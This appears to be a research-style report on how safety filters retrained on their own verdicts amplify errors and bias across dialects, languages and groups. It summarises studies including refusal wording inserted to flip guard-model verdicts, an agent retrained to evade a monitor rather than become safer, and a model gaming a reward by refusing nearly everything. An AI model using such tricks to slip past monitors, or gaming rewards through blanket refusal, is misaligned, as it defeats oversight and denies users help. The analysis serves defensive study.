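Errors can grow even if every label is correct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to places where they have previously found crime. The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, an officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

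If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting balls, so the split of visits does not come to reflect the equal rates. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the visits, with probability 1. Its slightly higher rate leads to more discoveries, which lead to more visits and still more discoveries.

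The team also ran the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the police. In simulations of 1,000 days, its share converged to 100%. Incidents that residents report can reduce this error, since reports don't depend on where police go. But even if reports make up half the data and reflect the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula still gives the first district about 60%, slightly above the correct share.

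Their correction discards discoveries in proportion to how often the police visit a district. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 90% of the visits and produces 90 discoveries while the other produces 10. Dropping 90% of the first district's discoveries and 10% of the second's leaves nine from each. Stripe used the same weighting for released payments, but multiplied records instead of deleting them. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn approached the true shares. The team also applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its predictions then fluctuated around the right values, though with considerable noise.

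A safety filter usually checks every response, so it doesn't neglect a subject the way the officer neglects a district, but its human reviewers might. If a developer assigns them to whichever subjects produced the most confirmed harm, chemistry at 11% could eventually take all the review time from cybersecurity at 10%. The correction would work here too, but only if every subject keeps some chance of review. User reports are a weaker safeguard than the crime reports in the urn model, which reflect the true rate of crime, because user reports don't reflect the true rate of harm.

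### Evidence from hospital models

The closest published parallel to retraining a filter on its own verdicts comes from intensive care. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors trust it, they may give the patient comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the records used to train the next model.

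The researchers simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. The first model had a false-positive rate of 20%, and each false positive changed a label from "survived" to "died". After every update, they reset the threshold to restore a 20% rate on the data they had collected. The rate on a clean test set still kept rising, because many of the model's mistakes matched the changed labels in the collected data. In one comparison, a model last updated in 1997 outperformed one updated on the changed labels, but a model updated on clean labels outperformed both.

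Much of the damage did not show up in AUC, a common measure of model quality. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In a simple logistic regression model, AUC stayed stable while the false-positive rate climbed, because the ranking of patients hardly changed as the threshold moved. A developer who monitors only a filter's AUC could miss the same failure.

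Adam and colleagues describe complete trust in the model as the worst case, and found that errors grew more slowly when doctors were more sceptical. An intervention log without review matches this worst case by default, because every verdict becomes a label. A filter's errors are easier to correct in one respect, though. A harmless answer is still harmless after the filter blocks it, so it can still be labelled correctly, whereas the patient in the example died and nobody can recover the right label from that outcome.

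The best remedy in the hospital simulation was to remove from the new training data every case the current model had flagged. That seems to conflict with Stripe's experience of training on data that lacked the fraud its old model had blocked. The results probably differ because the hospital models also kept their original training set, which included correctly labelled deaths. Discarding unreviewed blocks apparently works only if the training set has another source of harmful examples.

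Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested which design choices slow the loop, using the hospital records and two datasets on income and credit risk:

- The threshold that gave the best initial balance between precision and missed deaths had a false-positive rate of 19%. One with a rate of 9% gave better results on average in later years.
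- A four-layer neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false-positive rate was 20%, because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods against overfitting reduced the damage substantially.
- Correcting a random half of the false positives worked better than halving their number with a stricter threshold.
- Methods for finding mislabelled examples automatically did worse on these errors than on random ones. On the credit data, none did better than chance.

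The last two results matter most for a filter because they favour random human review over automatic cleaning. All these results come from simulations of fairly small models, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

Language models can also deteriorate in ways that the usual measures miss. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that bias grows as earlier models' outputs enter the training data of later ones. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies, differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of decline appeared. The differences grew even while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was improving. The effect was strongest when each model trained on its own outputs.

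None of the experiments described here retrains a language model and its safety filter together over several rounds. The policing and hospital studies have no generating model, and the language studies have no filter, so any account of how the two loops interact is an inference from studies of each loop separately.

### Success spoils the data

A log's precision falls as the base model improves. The drop is already noticeable when harmful responses halve, and it becomes severe after a larger improvement. Suppose retraining cuts the harmful share of the hypothetical system's one million responses from 1% to 0.1%, and the filter's error rates stay the same.

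| Harmful responses | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

After the improvement, 92% of the log consists of mistakes. The number of blocks falls by only 42%, although the number of harmful responses falls by 90%, so counting blocks would greatly underestimate progress. If the developer uses this log for another round of training, most of the penalties or refusals will teach the base model to avoid harmless responses. To keep precision at 48%, the filter's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. A review of 200 randomly chosen blocks would reveal the problem, since about 95 would be correct before the improvement and about 17 after it.

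Medicine has a related problem. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning appears in the data as a model error, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can leave its predictions miscalibrated, so that they no longer match how often the outcome occurs.

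This effect pushes a filter toward missing more harm, the opposite direction from the earlier loops. Suppose a filter blocks a programming agent's deletion command, the agent asks the user what to delete, and the task ends well. A system that labels each session by its outcome would record no harm, and training on that label would teach the filter to allow similar commands. The label should therefore describe what the blocked action would have done, not how the session ended.

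In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch, a system in use at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and medical records to learn how often an alert changed a patient's outcome, then simulated retraining. Each retraining on affected data lowered AUC by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up. Removing patients who had an alert and then no bad outcome seemed to help. The simulation setting that best matched the real system assumed that an alert saved the patient in only 10% of cases. A filter that blocks an action prevents the harm almost every time, so labels based on outcomes would probably distort its retraining more.

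### Labels from outside the loop

The feedback is harmless if enough independent information enters each round. Hardt proves this for an idealized language model that reproduces its training data exactly, which corresponds to k = 1. If real text makes up a constant share h of the training data and the model's own text the rest, each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − h. With h = 0.1, 22 rounds remove 90% of the error. The share of real text can shrink over time, but not too fast. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not.

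Old data can help or hurt, depending on their labels. Hardt found that fresh data correct the error much more slowly if a developer keeps all the model's earlier outputs. When 10% of each addition is real data, halving the remaining error takes roughly 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. In simulations where the original labels were correct, Adam and colleagues found that keeping the original data protected the model, and that frequent updates did more damage when old examples dropped out of the training set. Together, these results suggest keeping old labels that people have verified and discarding old verdicts that nobody has checked.

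The recurrence shows how much a correct starting set can help. Suppose k is 1.2, nobody adds human labels, and each filter learns only from the previous filter's verdicts. After 21 rounds, 46% of the labels are harmful. If the developer starts with 100,000 correct labels, adds 100,000 verdicts a round and keeps them all, only 1.7% are harmful after 21 rounds. The error still grows, but more slowly because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole.

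A fixed set of verified cases can also serve as a test that each new version must pass. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes software agents for credit screening that revise their own rules after every 500 cases. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they find the false alarms but almost none of the misses. In the example with one million responses, the same review policy would reveal all 9,900 wrong blocks but only about 50 of the 1,000 missed harms. A system that corrected only the errors found in review would keep loosening the filter. To prevent this, the credit system adopts a proposed change only if it passes a check on a separate pool of cases.

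New data from outside the loop, such as the training examples that Anthropic built from revised rules for Fable 5's biology filter, can also break the loop. But a collection of known attacks contains a far higher share of harmful examples than ordinary traffic. If the developer adds the collection without adjusting its weight, it raises the share of harmful labels and can make the filter flag more.

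Human labels count as independent only if the reviewers don't copy the filter. Suppose people label 30% of the items but accept the filter's verdict half the time. The independent share is then 15%, below the threshold of one sixth for k = 1.2, and an error rate that would have settled at 1.9% keeps growing. For this reason, Adam and colleagues recommend recording a doctor's opinion before and after the model's prediction appears, for a random sample of patients. A filter's reviewers could likewise judge each response before they see the filter's verdict.

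## Whose language and which harmless requests do the errors fall on?

The hypothetical filter stops 1% of harmless responses on average, but the rate can differ widely between groups of users. Suppose 5% of the harmless responses go to speakers of one dialect, and the filter stops 3% of those. The overall rate is still 1% if the filter stops about 0.9% of everyone else's. These speakers then receive 15% of the wrong blocks, and if nobody reviews the log, 15% of the mistaken "harmful" labels in the next training set come from their conversations.

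Researchers have documented such gaps in classifiers that detect toxic (abusive or hateful) text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the error came from the people who labeled the data, who called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the writer's likely dialect. Words that name minorities can also mislead a classifier. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and the classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

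### What detoxified models lost

Two experiments from 2021 showed that language models inherit these errors. Both teams used toxicity classifiers, or the labels those classifiers were trained on, to "detoxify" a model, that is, to make it less likely to write abusive text.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

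- They fine-tuned it on comments labeled non-toxic.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote, a method called PPLM.
- They combined its word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the toxicity data, a method called GeDi.
- They had it write ten outputs and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

Of these methods, fine-tuning on the non-toxic comments is the closest to retraining on what a filter let through. The team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They used harmless tweets in African American English, equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets that named a minority. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that named a minority.

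Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English and White-Aligned English. Perplexity was about three times higher on African American English before any detoxification, and almost 400 times higher under strong GeDi. The exact 400-fold figure means little because GeDi's default strength pushed perplexity close to infinity, but the team reports the same trend for every technique.

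Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with the original model's. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality fell further when the tweet was in African American English. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on these tweets as on White-Aligned ones. Speakers of the dialect would get a less useful model even when nothing they write is blocked.

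In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied the filter before training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document that a classifier called Perspective API scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are strict compared with the advisable range for moderating comments, 0.7 to 0.9, so the filter also removed many documents with inconclusive scores.

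The team measured the average loss (−ln p) per token. Without filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for text about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, but its loss increased the most. The filter created these two disadvantages and enlarged an existing one for African American English. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in that dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of White-Aligned tweets.

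The filtered model's remaining flags were also concentrated on one group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. Among flagged outputs from the model trained with the strictest filter, the figure was 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 outputs as a rough check and judged 32% of them to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Flags become less precise as the training succeeds, and here the mistakes were concentrated on outputs that named a minority. A developer who used these flags for another round of training would teach the model to avoid the word.

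Loss can also fail to show this kind of damage. Suppose a filter accepts a text x with probability c(x), which is never below ε, and the model writes a new text after each rejection. The probability of x changes from p(x) to p(x)c(x)/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least εp(x), so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

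−ln(ε)/n

If a filter accepted only one in 100 texts about female actors, the loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by no more than 0.046. That is about a quarter of the rise that the strictest training filter caused on the least toxic web pages. Yet texts about female actors would almost disappear from the model's output. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap in loss as evidence of bias, but they don't treat a small gap as evidence of fairness. Counting the texts the model writes about each group is a better test.

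### Perspective API as filter, label and judge

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training text and to score the finished models, as did many other researchers. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores the toxicity of short texts, and will close it at the end of 2026. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen are critiques, and the rest divide as follows.

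| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

These uses are circular. Developers removed text from training data when Perspective scored it as toxic. Researchers used its scores as labels for new classifiers and for methods of steering language models. They then evaluated the results with Perspective, or with benchmarks that Perspective had labeled.

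If Perspective scores harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, filtering removes those sentences from the training data. The model then writes fewer of them and gets a better toxicity score, so the original error appears in the evaluation as an improvement.

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure and ran a public competition to address it. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English and slurs that minorities had reclaimed, while missing much of the hate aimed at minorities. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure these differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had labeled the training data or what instructions they followed.

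The score was also easy to misread. Welbl and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized it to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On such a dataset, a score of 0.7 would mean odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of real comments are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 297, or a probability of about 2.3%. A researcher who labeled every text scoring above 0.7 as "toxic" could therefore mislabel many harmless texts.

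Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public record of changes. In a 2023 experiment cited in the review, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark whose labels came from Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by a net 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A developer who compared an old language model's original score with a new one's current score could have seen a large improvement that came entirely from changes in the scoring tool.

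The review has strong evidence for each part of the self-reinforcing loop but weaker evidence for their combined effect. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They did not measure whether errors grew from one generation of models to the next, and the conditions for runaway growth are hard to meet. They also note that Perspective's failures are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the volume of criticism doesn't show that it was worse than closed competitors.

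Human ratings exposed the problem in the 2021 experiment. Welbl and colleagues gave their models the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. According to Perspective, the strictly filtered model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 22% of the African American English tweets and 14% of the White-Aligned ones. People who rated 100 continuations from each group found similar, very low levels of toxicity in both. Without those ratings, the team might have concluded that the model needed still more detoxification for African American English.

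### How an image filter changed who appeared

OpenAI found a similar effect in images and measured a way to reduce it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, which generates pictures from text. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the content policy.

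To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests this difference may arise because the dataset shows women in sexualized contexts more often and because the classifiers themselves are biased.

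OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the surviving images more weight. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of what remains are cats, so each dog has to count twice. For real images, where nobody has listed the categories in advance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image's weight was

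P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories that the filter thinned out, since a powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. On the examples that had shown bias, the retrained model behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data. Reweighting is meant only to undo the filter's effect, so any imbalance in the original data remains. Like Stripe's weighting of released payments, it also works only where some examples of each kind got past the filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next model, again mentions biases that the filtering classifier may have learned.

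A developer who trains on the responses that a filter let through could run the same check without human labels by comparing word frequencies before and after filtering. If the frequency of a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" drops much more than that of other words, reviewers could look for false positives among the removed responses that contain it.

### When a filter learns from a model's refusals

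Errors can also pass from the base model to the filter. A guard model is a safety filter built from a language model, and many guard models learn from pairs of prompts and responses labeled harmful or harmless. Developers often take the harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse dangerous prompts, and the harmful ones from models without it. As a result, refusal wording in these datasets is almost always labeled "harmless".

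*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two such datasets. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, and every refusal is labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model trained on these data can score well by recognizing refusal language without checking the rest of the response.

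The team tested nine guard models from six families. They took responses that people had judged harmful, inserted a sentence of refusal wording, and left the harmful content unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they inserted three sentences that did not refuse anything. The table gives results for the five guards with known training data, on 282 harmful responses.

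| Guard model | Training data | Changed by refusal wording | Changed by other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

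The other four guards, two versions each of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, changed their verdicts on 6% to 18% of the responses. Their developers have not disclosed the training data. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. On a second test set, the rate of changed verdicts for WildGuard reached 59%.

The comparison with non-refusing sentences is strong evidence that refusal wording caused most of WildGuard's changes. The evidence about the training data is more indirect, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Still, training data could plausibly explain why some guards were resistant. Aegis2's training data includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help, which may keep a guard from associating "harmless" with one stock phrase.

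Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They used 300 cases in which refusal wording had wrongly changed the guard's verdict to find the internal components most responsible, then switched off those components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard. The average rate of changed verdicts fell by 79%, from 16.4% to 3.4%, with a similar reduction on the second test set. Accuracy at detecting harm hardly changed on average, and the guards could still recognize real refusals. The repair worked least well on the smaller GuardReasoner, where refusal wording still changed the verdict in 11.7% of cases.

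An unreviewed intervention log could easily produce the same bias. When the filter replaces each blocked answer with a stock refusal, the log labels every refusal "safe" and every blocked answer "harmful". A developer who trains the next filter on those pairs repeats the imbalance in WildGuardMix. Adding partial answers like those from OpenAI's safe-completion training would help, because they are safe without being refusals. The training set also needs responses labeled "harmful" that contain both refusal wording and harmful content.

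### Languages, dialects and professions in 2026

Newer filters still work much worse in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. Others expressed hatred without slurs or swear words. The table shows results for two of the guard models in four languages.

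| Language | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion: harmless flagged | Hate missed | PolyGuard, 7 billion: harmless flagged | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

More capable guard models did better in most languages, but not all. Average AUC in nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest model to 0.81 with the two larger ones (0.5 is chance). In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. In these two languages, moving the threshold would mostly trade missed hate for wrongly blocked speech.

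These rates would be much lower on ordinary text, because the sentences were chosen to be hard. The guard models are mainly meant to judge requests to an AI system, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the researchers work for a moderation company. The differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates, though the sentences may be harder in some languages than in others. In French, for example, native speakers had labeled 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful.

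Filters can also make more errors on some dialects of a well-resourced language. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports an audit of filters for image generators across five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard American English. Spelling errors of a similar size did not explain the gap, which suggests that the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar text. Indian English showed almost no penalty. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, are about 4% less accurate on African American Language. A base model can therefore pick up a dialect penalty from its reward signal even if the safety filter is fair.

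The evidence on over-refusal in base models is mixed. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built harmless prompts in up to 60 languages by replacing the dangerous parts of harmful ones. On one set, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused an average of 31.8% across languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Both answered fewer than 1% of the translated harmful prompts, so a model could be safe on this test without frequently refusing harmless prompts.

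However, when experts reviewed a sample of the prompts labeled harmless, they agreed with only 65% of the labels. GPT-OSS-20B refused 45.1% of the prompts in a second set. Even if 35% of those prompts were harmful and the model refused all of them, it would still have wrongly refused at least 10% of the set. By the same reasoning, all of its refusals on the first set could have been justified.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, models failed mainly by answering harmful prompts. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts on average, so over-refusal may not be the main problem for speakers of these languages. The models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, so the models apparently detected the harm but did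 not act on it. Adding unreviewed refusals to the training data of such models could raise over-refusal without correcting that failure where it is most common.

A user's profession can also matter. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or law firm might run on its own computers. Describing a legal role or authority made the models refuse more harmless questions about criminal law. The paper also cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorization increased refusals. Lawyers and security staff have to ask about crimes and attacks, so a log that pools all users' requests may contain many false positives from these groups and few harmless examples to offset those errors.

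### Measuring false positives group by group

An audit can run the filter on text that is known to be harmless and compare the share it stops in each group. The number of items needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For two groups with true false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

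The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 1.5%, the sum in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0148 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 7,700.

| Rates to tell apart | Harmless items per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | About 770 |
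| 10% and 20% | About 200 |

Many existing tests are far too small for the finer comparisons. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would stop two or three of them, and one with a 1.5% rate would stop about four.

If 1% of ordinary traffic is harmful, a random sample of about 7,800 responses per group contains about 7,700 harmless ones. Reviewers need to read only the responses that the filter stopped, which would be fewer than 200 per group in the example, because the few harmful responses that got through barely change the total. Finding out which group each response belongs to is harder, since guessing a user's dialect or background from private messages raises problems of accuracy and privacy. Asking speakers of each dialect to write test items is safer, but invented items may not resemble real requests.

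The reviewers should also know the dialect or language well, because reviewers who misread harmless slang as the filter does would hide the difference between the groups.

When many groups are compared, chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. The average gap between the highest and lowest measured rates was 9.2 percentage points with 100 items per language, and still 4.6 with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce, then reporting how far the real gap exceeds it. They also recommend reporting the worst-served group's error rate with its margin of error, because that figure describes the people most affected.

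The same audit should include harmful items, because a low false-positive rate can mean that the filter detects little. Of the eleven languages tested, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it also missed 77% of the hate directed at people in that language. An audit that counted only false positives would make those speakers appear the best served.

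## Does the model learn to be safe or only to avoid the filter?

A developer who retrains a base model on its intervention log hopes for fewer interventions, but a drop can have more than one cause. Suppose a monitor, here a filter that watches whole runs, never raises a false alarm. Before retraining, an agent misbehaves in 100 of its runs and the monitor catches 90% of them. After retraining, the same number of tasks produces 18 alerts instead of 90.

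| | Bad runs | Share caught | Alerts | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After, if the agent is safer | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| After, if the agent avoids the monitor | 100 | 18% | 18 | 82 |

The number of missed runs falls to 2 in one case and rises to 82 in the other, but the monitor's log contains 18 alerts in both. Reviewing the alerts doesn't help, because all 18 are correct in both cases. Testing the monitor on the 100 bad runs stored from before doesn't help either, because the monitor hasn't changed and would still catch 90 of them. In the worse case, the agent now misbehaves in ways that the monitor is less likely to recognize. Cases in between also fit the log, such as 40 bad runs of which the monitor catches 45%.

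### Why outputs may crowd at the threshold

Ball and Haupt argue that penalizing a model for being filtered can be expected to leave its answers just below the filter's threshold, even when the filter is reasonably good. Suppose the filter stops every answer that scores 0.5 or more, and training subtracts a fixed penalty for each stop. A small change that lowers an answer's score from 0.55 to 0.49 avoids the penalty. Lowering it further, to 0.10, brings no extra reward and may make the answer less helpful. A small scoring error is enough to reverse the filter's verdict on an answer so close to the threshold.

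The strength of this effect depends on the penalty. A penalty that grows with the score would keep pushing an answer's score down after it fell below the threshold. Ball and Haupt did not train a comparison model to minimize its chance of being filtered, so their experiments don't measure how much crowding the usual approach causes.

Their alternative starts from a theorem about the model and filter as one system. Let U₀(t) be the average value of showing an output with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

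- U₀(t) never rises as the score rises.
- U₁(t) never falls as the score rises.
- The threshold τ is at the point where the two are equal, so U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

The system takes the better option at each score, so its value is U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}. For any score below the threshold,

U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t)

When the score is below the threshold τ, showing the output is the better option and is worth at least as much as it is at τ. The same argument in reverse applies to scores above τ, so the system's value is lowest at τ.

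For example, if the score equals the probability of harm, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, then U₀(t) = 1 − 2t and U₁(t) = 2t − 1. An output scored 0.5 is worth 0 on average, while outputs scored 0.1 and 0.9 are each worth 0.8.

The theorem's most important assumption is that a higher score means a higher chance of harm. If a filter gives a new kind of attack a score of 0.02, moving outputs toward that score makes the system worse. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could produce more outputs on which the classifier is confident and wrong. That would resemble the case with 82 missed runs.

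### A reward for being easy to classify

Ball and Haupt call their method Boundary Guidance. It trains the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a separate model's score for the quality of the answer and t is the filter's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. The second term pays for distance from the threshold in either direction.

| Filter's score, t | Bonus, \|t − 0.5\| | What the filter does |
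|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Shows the answer |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | Shows the answer |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | Stops the answer |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | Stops the answer |

A clearly unsafe answer thus earns the same bonus as a clearly safe one. This is deliberate, because the filter can easily stop the unsafe answer. The bonus improves the combination of base model and filter, but it may leave the base model more dangerous on its own. Only u can favor the safe answer, and only if the model that supplies u scores safe answers higher.

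The theorem does not fully justify giving the same bonus on both sides of the threshold, because it compares only scores on the same side. Suppose blocking an answer is always worth 0, while showing one is still worth 1 − 2t. All three assumptions still hold. An answer scoring 0.4 is then worth 0.2 to the system and one scoring 0.95 is worth 0, but the first gets a bonus of 0.1 and the second gets 0.45.

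### What the experiments found

Ball and Haupt trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one version of Google's Gemma 2, using Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The training set contained 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Answers could be at most 96 tokens long.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that played no part in the training, then graded helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. When the filter stopped an answer, the team gave it the lowest score on both scales. Every score in the table therefore describes the model and filter together.

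| Model | Harmfulness before → after | Helpfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and the one drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But Ball and Haupt trained each version only once, so the significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

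The boundary term may also contribute less than the table suggests. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion model on u alone, it scored 0.03 for harmfulness and 2.76 for helpfulness, about the same as with the full reward. Gemma did clearly better with the full reward, scoring 0.04 for harmfulness against 0.11 with u alone. The smallest model did slightly worse on both measures with the full reward than with u alone. The boundary term without u worked about as well as the full reward on the three larger models, so either signal alone seems to be enough for the 7-billion model.

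A model can earn this reward without being useful. In the same experiment, the smallest model began to refuse nearly everything when trained on the boundary term alone, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is easy to classify as safe, so it earns a high bonus whatever the question was.

Other changes to the setup show how far the results extend:

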